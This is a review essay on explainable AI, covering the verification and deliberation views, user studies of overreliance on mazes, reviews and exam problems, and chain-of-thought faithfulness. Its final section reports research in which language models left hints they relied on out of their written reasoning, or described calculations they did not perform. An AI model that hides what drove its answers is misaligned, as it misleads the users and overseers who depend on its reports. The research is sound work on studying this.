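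This position is more cautious than the one MYCIN's designers took, and it suits systems whose reasoning nobody can print out. However, a clerk who knows that the model misreads one date in fifty understands it fairly well but still doesn't know whether it misread a date in this letter.

### Verification: a check the user can afford

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. Knowing how a model works may help people debug or audit it, but for deciding a single case they call an explanation's faithfulness to the model's workings "largely irrelevant".

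Their main example is a maze. Someone has to decide whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI answers yes or no. With only the answer, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also highlights a route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. They then need to solve the maze only if the AI's route fails.

A working route confirms that a maze can be solved, but a failed route doesn't confirm that it can't, because another route might work. For a maze drawn on paper, an unbroken line of wall that cuts the entrance off from the exit can show that no route exists. Whether an explanation lets users check an answer can therefore depend on the answer as well as the task.

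Fok and Weld compare the maze with NP-complete problems. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution (a *certificate*) to one of these problems, but nobody has found a method that always produces a solution quickly. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. With 20 points, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to assign the colours. If the network has 40 links, checking a finished colouring takes only 40 comparisons. Mazes aren't NP-complete, because computers can solve large ones quickly. But for a person looking at a maze, finding a route is similarly much more work than checking one.

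This gap allows a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone. Suppose the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and solves the problem alone when it isn't. If the AI is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, together they are right with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that labels only 10% of images correctly raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. An AI with 90% accuracy would raise it to 98%. If the person couldn't tell that AI's good answers from its bad ones, they could do no better than accept them all and be right 90% of the time. The formula assumes that checks never fail and that the person does as well on the AI's mistakes as on everything else, so the gain is smaller if both fail on the same cases.

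The check doesn't have to be complete. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of the route would still save enough effort to help. But if the question is which of three exits is closest, they predict that showing only the route to the recommended exit won't help much, and that the AI should show the shortest route to each. The user would still have to trust that each route was the shortest to its exit.

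Their case against requiring faithfulness draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who argued that people often reach an answer by quick intuition and justify it afterwards. The justification doesn't describe how they got the answer, but someone else can still use it to check the answer. A printout of every weight in a large statistical model would be completely faithful but useless for checking. Fok and Weld limit this argument to a single, isolated decision, and accept that faithful explanations may teach people over time what an AI is good at. This limit matters for a clerk who handles 200 letters a day. If faithful explanations showed that the model read its dates from scanned delivery labels, the clerk could learn to double-check the dates on smudged labels.

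Fok and Weld also admit that the AI's answer is hard to check in many tasks. Whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, so no explanation given at the hearing can show whether the prediction is right. Loan decisions are similar. The theory predicts that explanations will rarely help people outperform the AI in either case, even though people often demand explanations for these decisions.

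### How strong is the evidence for verification?

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from 25 papers. For each result they record whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the person and the AI achieved complementary performance.

| Explanation enabled verification? | Complementary performance? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | Unclear, because the AI's answers and confidence scores achieved it without explanations | 3 |
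| No | No | 21 |

The five successes came from trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. Most of the failures came from tasks such as predicting income or reoffending, with explanations that showed *feature importance*, meaning which inputs weighed most in the AI's decision.

The five "yes" labels match the five clear successes exactly, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Labels assigned at random would have had a 1 in 118,755 chance of matching. It is less clear whether Fok and Weld classified the explanations independently of the results. They give no procedure for deciding which explanations enable verification, such as a written rule or judges who hadn't seen the outcomes.

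Some of the labels in the table could have been different. A written rationale for multiple-choice questions about long documents counts as not enabling verification, while interactive rationales for long-form multiple-choice questions count as enabling it. The interaction may explain the difference. But a user who asks a model for more reasons is still relying on that model, so it isn't obvious that this lets them verify the answer, and someone who didn't know the results might have labelled the interactive rationales differently.

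Fok and Weld also accept an exception that the table doesn't show, which is that an explanation can sometimes help by exposing a mistake so obvious that the user stops trusting the answer, as when an AI that diagnoses lung cancer highlights something outside the lung. They cite two studies in which explanations improved joint performance by revealing errors. One is among the table's three unclear results, and the other, by Valerie Chen, Liao, Vaughan and Gagan Bansal, isn't in the table.

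The type of task could also explain part of the pattern, because the successes all came from mazes and question answering, while most of the failures came from other tasks, such as predicting reoffending, spotting fake reviews and classifying images. The table is best read as a hypothesis that fits the results Fok and Weld knew about. To test it, researchers would have to measure how long people take to check an answer with each explanation, then use those times to predict the outcome of a new experiment. Fok and Weld's conjecture about the three exits would be a good place to start.

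### Deliberation: the user's own thinking

Miller helped to popularize contrastive explanations, but in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) he objects that they defend the machine's choice. They give reasons for the recommended option and against the others, so a user who suspects that another option is right learns nothing that supports it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this approach "recommend and defend".

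Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. They were choosing from descriptions, though, and might choose differently with a deadline in an hour.

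He models his proposal, *evaluative AI*, on Prudence and illustrates it with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights three of seven possible diagnoses that seem likely, without ranking them, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists evidence in favour (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding) and evidence against (its asymmetric shape, its itchiness and a recent change of colour). The doctor can then examine the other two diagnoses in the same way before deciding. The MYCIN team's retrospective describes two early programs with a similar design, NESTOR, which criticized users' diagnoses, and a version of ONCOCIN adapted to criticize doctors' treatment plans.

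Miller bases the design on research into how experts decide. In Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Miller therefore wants tools to help people test their intuition rather than suppress it.

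This distinguishes evaluative AI from cognitive forcing, which includes making users answer before they see the AI's recommendation. In Miller's terms, cognitive forcing is still Bluster, because the evidence users see after thinking for themselves still concerns only the AI's choice.

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He hopes that choosing which options to examine will keep them from doing so, but he calls this "a very real risk". He also expects evaluative AI to take more effort than accepting a recommendation, and he expects users to like it less. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which decisions were more accurate and people relied less on the AI, with slightly more underreliance. Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions that have medium or high stakes and leave time to explore,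 so it isn't meant for a clerk with 200 letters a day.

Evaluative AI also depends on the quality of its evidence. A model that misread the delivery date would list "36 days since delivery" as a point against a refund, and a thoughtful clerk would weigh it as if it were true. Three false points on one side and none on the other could mislead even someone who deliberates carefully. The initial filter carries a similar risk, since a doctor may never consider a diagnosis that the tool left out.

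Other questions can't be settled by any fact. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) begins with an example from a study that Sarkar and his colleagues ran of people using Microsoft's Bing chatbot. A history professor asked it how we should evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. The chatbot replied that the general consensus was that he was a complex and contradictory figure who championed democracy but owned hundreds of slaves and fathered several children with one of them. Sarkar argues that words such as "error" and "hallucination" don't fit such judgements. A historian would want to know who constructed the account and why, what other accounts exist, and which to believe.

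A reader can check parts of the reply, such as whether Jefferson owned hundreds of slaves. A survey of historians could test whether they agree on anything like the "consensus". But a reader could confirm all of this and still have no view on Jefferson's legacy.

Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks AI should sometimes act as a *provocateur*. It would point out weak arguments and hidden assumptions, offer other perspectives, and ask whether the task is worth doing, instead of writing the report. In the Jefferson case, it could have added questions to help the reader judge the reply, or replaced the prose with a map of the arguments for and against. He is encouraged by an education project that improved students' reading comprehension by periodically asking them questions, such as what image they had formed from the text. He acknowledges that the results may not carry over to professionals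 and that constant criticism would frustrate users.

He is impatient with verification. In a footnote he calls his own passage on techniques for improving correctness a *non sequitur* that he had to include for peer review. He grants that these techniques help when quality can be measured objectively, but says it rarely can be when a task requires critical thinking. That seems overstated for office work. A refund letter calls for judgement about what the customer deserves, but it also contains a date that can be checked, and most reports similarly combine judgement with checkable facts.

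Sarkar also has a different aim from Fok and Weld, who want better decisions. He wants people to keep and improve their ability to think. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024), which develops his idea, describes the loss of that ability as a greater problem than factual errors. *It makes you think* (2025) considers the objection that users may not need to do any of the critical thinking themselves if the final report is good and the thinking happened somewhere, perhaps in a second AI system. It argues that designers should still try to improve the user's own thinking and build a lasting skill, though someone who only needs the refund letter to be right may reasonably disagree.

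### Where the predictions differ

The three views make different predictions about what happens when a designer changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Explanation | Verification | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the system's reasons, with nothing to check them against | Users reject more wrong answers | Users get no better at telling right from wrong, and may accept more of both | Little gain, because users have already settled on the recommendation |
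| Replace a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one that is just as easy to check | Users do worse | No difference in a single decision | No clear prediction |
| Add evidence that settles the answer in seconds | Some gain | Large gain | Gain only if users stop to look |
| Keep the evidence but remove the recommendation | Little change | Little change | Users catch more errors but like the interface less |
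| Ask a question that has no checkable answer | Reasons still help | Explanations rarely help | Counter-arguments improve users' reasoning |

These summaries simplify the views. Liao and Vaughan, for instance, don't claim that every explanation helps every user, and Fok and Weld think checkable explanations would make cognitive forcing work better by reducing the effort it requires.

An experiment with refund letters could test several of the predictions. Researchers would give four groups of clerks the same 100 complaints, including 20 in which the model had misread the delivery date. The first group would see only the draft letter. The second would also see the model's reason, including the date it used, and the third would see the draft next to the delivery record. The fourth would see the record and the points for and against a refund, but no draft. If the second group caught many more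 wrong dates than the first, the result would support the explanation view. A large improvement only in the third and fourth groups would support verification, and a clear lead for the fourth would support deliberation. The researchers would also have to count the correct refusals that each group overturned and record how long the clerks took. Testing Sarkar's concern about lasting skill would require a second round some weeks later, in which all the clerks answered complaints without AI.

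## Whether explanations help users tell right answers from wrong ones

Researchers have used beer reviews, mazes, moral dilemmas and exam problems to test whether explanations help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In some experiments, explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes. In others, people who saw explanations accepted more of the AI's answers, including more of the wrong ones. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the explanations for wrong answers looked like and how hard they were to check.

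### More agreement with right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier results in which people did better with an AI that explained its recommendations. In all eight, however, the AI alone did better still. For example, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51.1% right by themselves and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 87.0%. When an AI is much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about which of its answers are wrong.

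Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, close to how people scored alone in pilot tests. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and after screening, about 100 completed each version of each task. In the review tasks, participants earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

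Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the basic explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote a short, competent argument for whichever option the AI had chosen, even when that option was wrong.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they also saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone. Adding basic highlights resulted in 88% accuracy, which wasn't significantly different. Adding explanations to the confidence scores didn't significantly improve accuracy on the book or LSAT tasks either.

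On the beer and LSAT tasks, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out in the averages.

On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the book reviews the AI got wrong were ones most people found easy. Participants learned after each review whether they had judged it correctly, so those who saw the AI make obvious mistakes may have come to rely on it less. This is a guess, but it fits the finding that the book group was the most likely to report ignoring the AI.

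Bansal and colleagues also tested a version that highlighted the evidence for both verdicts, and an "adaptive" version that did so only when the AI's confidence was low. The adaptive version made people agree with the AI less often in those cases, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Having a person choose the highlighted passages didn't help either.

In this study, seven of the AI's eight mistakes in each set of reviews fell in the half where its confidence was lower. People could tell from the confidence score alone where to be careful, which left less for the explanatory highlights to add. The study therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless to someone who has no reliable confidence score.

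### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought that earlier studies had used the wrong tasks, because in many of them checking the AI's explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal, for instance, saves little effort by checking an AI's estimate for each ingredient. It isn't surprising if people skip the check in such tasks.

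In an alternative account, overreliance is a choice. People can accept the AI's answer, solve the problem themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. They weigh the effort of each option against its benefit, often unconsciously. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking the answer more attractive than accepting it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a right answer is worth 100 points and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer takes no effort and earns 80 points on average. Someone who correctly solves the problem alone earns 100 points, minus a deduction for the effort. Someone who checks the AI's answer loses points for the effort of checking every time, and for the effort of solving the problem in the 20% of cases where the answer is wrong.

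| Maze | Accept | Solve | Check, and solve only if the answer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (solving costs 5), with the AI's route drawn on it (checking costs 4) | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| Hard (solving costs 50), no route | 80 | 50 | Same as solving |
| Hard, with the route drawn on it (checking costs 5) | 80 | 50 | 85 |
| Hard, with the route described in words (checking costs 30) | 80 | 50 | 60 |

In the easy maze, people have good reason to solve it themselves or check the AI's answer whether or not they see a route, so the explanation makes no difference. In the hard maze, checking the AI's answer is the best choice when the route is drawn, but accepting it unchecked is better when the route is written. Higher stakes can also make solving the better choice, even without an explanation. If a right answer in the hard maze were worth 300 points, accepting the AI's answer would be worth 240 and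 solving the maze 250.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, 170 people saw only the recommendation, and another 170 also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

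Highlighted routes reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not in the smallest (10 by 10). Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected an effect in the 25-by-25 mazes but didn't find a clear one. This result is consistent with the model but couldn't have been predicted from it, because the model doesn't specify how hard a task must be before explanations help.

The second experiment is better evidence for the model because the explanations differed mainly in how hard they were to use. Another 170 people received the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right…") beside the maze. In the medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the route drawn on the maze. An exploratory analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation, even though the directions contained all the information needed to find the mistake.

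In the fourth experiment, 114 people worked on large mazes and earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. They accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers paid more, and the drawn routes again reduced overreliance. In the fifth experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to follow.

The most dramatic result came from the smallest group, the 15 people in the third experiment who saw routes that turned blue after crossing a wall. Each person saw three wrong answers, about 45 in total, and nobody accepted any of them. But an AI that could tell where its own route crossed a wall could look for a different route instead. The design makes more sense if a separate program marks the errors. At the complaints desk, for example, a simple program could compare the date in each letter with the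 delivery record and turn any mismatch blue.

In the maze experiments, every wrong answer also had a visible flaw. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed them this way so that uninformative explanations wouldn't confuse the results. Participants had also practised with the AI and seen it make mistakes. The experiments therefore show what explanations can do when errors are visible and people expect them, but a language model's explanation may contain no error as obvious as a line through a wall.

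### What readers notice in a language model's reasons

In 2025, Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested how people use a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle false AI answers. People also rated explained answers more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions. But they relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its response contained noticeable inconsistencies.

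Blanchard and colleagues interpret this much as Vasconcelos and colleagues would: a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to judge. The drop in follow-up questions is a bad sign for the hope that explanations will encourage scrutiny.

Inconsistencies help readers notice wrong answers because readers can find them without checking another source. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) says the 2025 experiment found people largely sensitive to whether a model's response was consistent, but less so to whether it was correct. For example, a careful reader can see that something is wrong if a reply gives a deadline as Friday in one sentence and Monday in the next, but if it wrongly says Friday throughout, the reader has to know the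 real date to notice the error.

Chen and colleagues followed this up with a study of 604 people, some of whom first watched a short video about language models. Those whose video presented the models as machines were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. This gives Shneiderman some support in his argument with Muller about whether it matters what people call these systems. But Chen and colleagues describe the effects on reliance as nuanced, and a contradiction is easier to notice than a consistent mistake.

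Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how well people notice particular kinds of flaws in a model's reasoning. The model judged whether the behaviour in 400 everyday moral situations, each presented with a picture and a short text, was acceptable, and gave its reasoning step by step. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Each of the 800 participants read one example, said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with the judgement and whether they would trust the system with similar ones.

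| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When a reasoning step was missing, 39.4% of readers reported an error, but 15.5% reported one even when the reasoning was intact. The missing step therefore led only about 24 in 100 more readers to object, compared with about 54 for a contradiction. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common flaw in real reasoning from six models that handle both images and text.

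A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to find a missing step they have to think of something the explanation doesn't mention. For example, if the shop's refusal cites the 30-day limit but leaves out the delivery date, the reader has to notice that the date is missing.

Compared with neutral wording, confident phrases such as "without doubt" also made the odds of a reader reporting an error about 40% lower. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

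Park and colleagues instead emphasize that agreement and trust were closely correlated (*r* = 0.82), and that people who agreed with the judgement were somewhat less likely to report an error (*r* = −0.29). They conclude that people's trust mostly reflects whether they like the verdict, whatever the quality of the reasoning. That may well be true, but these correlations can't establish it. Someone who agrees with a verdict may read the reasoning less carefully, or someone who finds an error may stop agreeing. The questions about agreement and trust also came one after the other on the same kind of scale, which tends to make answers similar. And trust did depend partly on the reasoning, since a contradiction or an invented detail lowered it by about a point on average.

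The moral judgements had no answer that everyone would accept as correct, so this study is better evidence about noticing bad reasoning than about rejecting wrong answers. Participants were also prompted to look for errors, since the first question was whether there was one. People reading a chatbot's reply for their own purposes don't get that prompt and would probably notice fewer errors.

### Exam problems that most users couldn't solve

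Users often ask language models questions they can't answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow parts of a solution but usually not enough to produce one.

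Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model whose reasoning traces are visible. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. The study randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, although the reported percentages for two groups are consistent with 24 people rather than 25.

One group saw only the answers. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of it, which is closer to what users of most commercial chatbots see. The fourth group read another model's argument that the answer was correct. That model had to argue for R1's answer whether or not it was right, so the group read four arguments for wrong answers. The fifth group read the same model's reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might not.

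| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.1% |
| Case for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 57.5% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.5% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

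These figures come from the paper's appendix, except for the gaps, which are the differences between them. The accuracy figures in the main text differ from those in the appendix by up to 1.3 points.

In the table, people who saw full reasoning traces made correct judgements as often as people who saw explanations for and against the answer, and the gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers was just as wide. Every kind of explanation produced a wider gap than the answer alone. These results don't support the contrast in the abstract, which calls reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and describes the for-and-against format as the only one that made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

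The groups that saw summaries, full traces, or for-and-against explanations all accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the group without explanations, though the full-trace group's lead on wrong answers was only a fraction of a point. But the paper also describes the for-and-against group as the only one that did both.

The significance tests compare each other group with the for-and-against group. People who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of judging correctly (*p* = .032). People who saw a one-sided case had 73% higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (*p* = .017). People who saw full traces didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy (odds ratio 1.01, *p* = .933) or in accepting wrong answers (odds ratio 1.40, *p* = .139). The paper doesn't report a test of full traces against answers alone, but one might well have favoured traces too, since the trace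 group was as accurate as the for-and-against group.

Even the two significant results are fragile. They come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and problems. In a simpler comparison, the for-and-against group was 7.3 points more accurate than the group without explanations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.6 to 17.0. The paper reports 15 such tests and no correction for their number. With 25 people per group, the study can't reliably detect modest differences, and it would be worth repeating with several hundred.

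The best-supported result is that giving users the case for and against an answer works better than giving only the case for it. Compared with full traces, the for-and-against format mainly made people more reluctant to accept any answer. They rejected 53% of the wrong answers, compared with 46% for the trace group, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Even the two best groups averaged slightly fewer than five correct judgements out of eight, compared with the four expected from random guessing.

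Participants' views of which explanations helped them were also a poor guide to which ones to use. When asked whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided cases and only 56.5% of the full traces, even though the one-sided cases came from a different model, which hadn't produced the answer. People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't, but they judged correctly less often when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). A company that chose its explanations by asking users what they found helpful might choose the kind that led them to accept the most wrong answers.

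### What has to differ between right and wrong answers

An explanation can help a reader catch errors only if explanations for wrong answers look different from explanations for right ones. In the mazes, anyone who followed the route could see the difference. For the LSAT questions, a researcher had given right and wrong options equally polished arguments, so readers had little to distinguish them by. The exam problems were in between, since a wrong derivation usually contains a wrong step, but many participants couldn't recognize it.

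The for-and-against format doesn't remove this difficulty. One of the study's problems was an integral that R1 had solved correctly. The case against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make on this kind of problem, such as treating an even function as odd, but R1 hadn't made any of them. A reader who knows calculus can check and dismiss these objections, but someone who doesn't will find it hard to tell them from valid ones. This may be why people who saw both sides rejected more of the right answers than people who saw full traces.

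Users who can already solve a problem may also not need an explanation. Before seeing each answer, participants in the exam study said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, people who saw only R1's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who also saw the case for and against. Among those who said they couldn't solve the problem, people without an explanation were right 46.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the for-and-against format and 58.9% for full traces. Palod and colleagues don't test these differences, and some may rest on very few answers. But it makes sense that people who can already solve a problem gain little from an explanation, and that reading a list of possible objections might even lead them to abandon a correct judgement.

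The AI's accuracy also affects which format is best. If the model were right 90% of the time instead of half, and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, they would judge about 72 of every 100 answers correctly with full traces and about 66 with the for-and-against format. Accepting every answer would give 90 correct judgements. Compared with full traces, the for-and-against format would prevent 0.7 wrong acceptances per 100 answers, but it would also make people reject 6.6 more right answers. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In practice, people would probably accept more answers as they learned how good the model was, which would change these figures.

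This makes it risky to apply the results to newer models. If the models make fewer mistakes, each unnecessary objection does more harm, and the remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot. Experts might do much better than these participants. The four studies of reviews, mazes, moral judgements and exam problems all recruited members of the public through online platforms, and none tested professionals on answers in their own field. A doctor who reads a model's reasoning about a patient might notice a missing step that a layperson would overlook. But the doctor could also form an opinion without the model, so it is less clear how much the explanation would add.

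There is also some evidence for explaining where a system tends to fail, as Liao and Vaughan recommend, instead of explaining each answer. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which describing the kinds of cases an AI got wrong helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three domains. For the clerk at the complaints desk, the equivalent would be a warning about smudged delivery labels.

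## Whether a model's stated reasoning is the reasoning it used

The exam study showed that people can find an account of a model's reasoning helpful even when a different model wrote it. To test whether such an account is true, researchers change the model's input, its written reasoning or its internal computation, and see what happens to the answer.

### More generated text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the text before it. When a user asks why it gave an answer, the model generates the explanation the same way, instead of printing a record of its steps as MYCIN did.

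Unlike a post hoc explanation, a reasoning trace (also called a *chain of thought*) comes before the answer, so the answer can depend on it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that written steps can serve as a log of a system's thinking only if the system uses them to reason. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that written reasoning is usually judged by whether the answer is right, but a model can reach a right answer without using the steps it wrote.

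Even for simple addition, a model can describe a method it didn't use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

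A model's written steps are sometimes false too. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal signs of the intermediate step it had written down. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, they sometimes found no sign of the calculation it claimed to have done. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which the prompt for a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8, then presented that value as a step towards the answer.

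### Adding a hint

Nobody can trace every chatbot answer this way. Anthropic reports that analysing a prompt of only a few dozen words takes people several hours, and that the method captures just a fraction of the computation. Most researchers use a simpler test, in which they add a hint to a question, see whether it changes the model's answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

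Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave models example questions whose right answer was always the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for a new question, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks, according to Barez and colleagues.

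Both models are now old, and later ones generate much longer traces. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested two of the later models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using exam questions and six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete.

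Young repeated the test on 12 downloadable models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question without a hint, then with a hint pointing to a wrong option. A case counted only if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text to the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging reliance on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

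Young also scored the same cases with a keyword search, leaving unclear ones to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
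| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The keyword search accepted any reference to what the professor believes, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that belief. A trace could mention the professor and then include a statement that the model reached the same answer independently. Young had no human-labelled sample to check which method was more accurate.

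These rates therefore depend as much on the test as on the model. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study, nearly twice the rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement.

### Unfaithful or incomplete

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't an adequate explanation unless someone verifies it by other means. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Changing a step should change the conclusion, and the stated reasoning should produce the conclusion rather than merely justify it. The explanation should also disclose every critical cause, and its steps should be sound. Soundness is an odd requirement for faithfulness, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues admit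 this but still list all four as necessary.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) raises the concern that researchers already rely too much on chain-of-thought traces. Of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, it classifies 217 as basing methods or safety arguments on the assumption that the traces are faithful. The figure is approximate, because a language model did the classifying and the paper's first version gave a count of 244.

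Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any readable account of a model's computation has to leave things out. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the traces failed. When they replaced the failed traces with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so those traces had influenced the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

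They also generated many responses to each question and estimated how often at least one in a group would mention the hint. For one model given the professor's hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 responses. Extra responses made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the first result as a sign that the stated reasoning is incomplete. This is plausible, but it is little help to a user who sees one response. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 responses would have an 89% chance of including at least one mention, but a single response would still omit it 87% of the time.

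This dispute is partly about definitions, since Barez and colleagues say an explanation must be complete to be faithful and Zaman and Srivastava don't. Miller found that people's explanations are also selective. But a selective explanation may omit the very factor the user is asking about.

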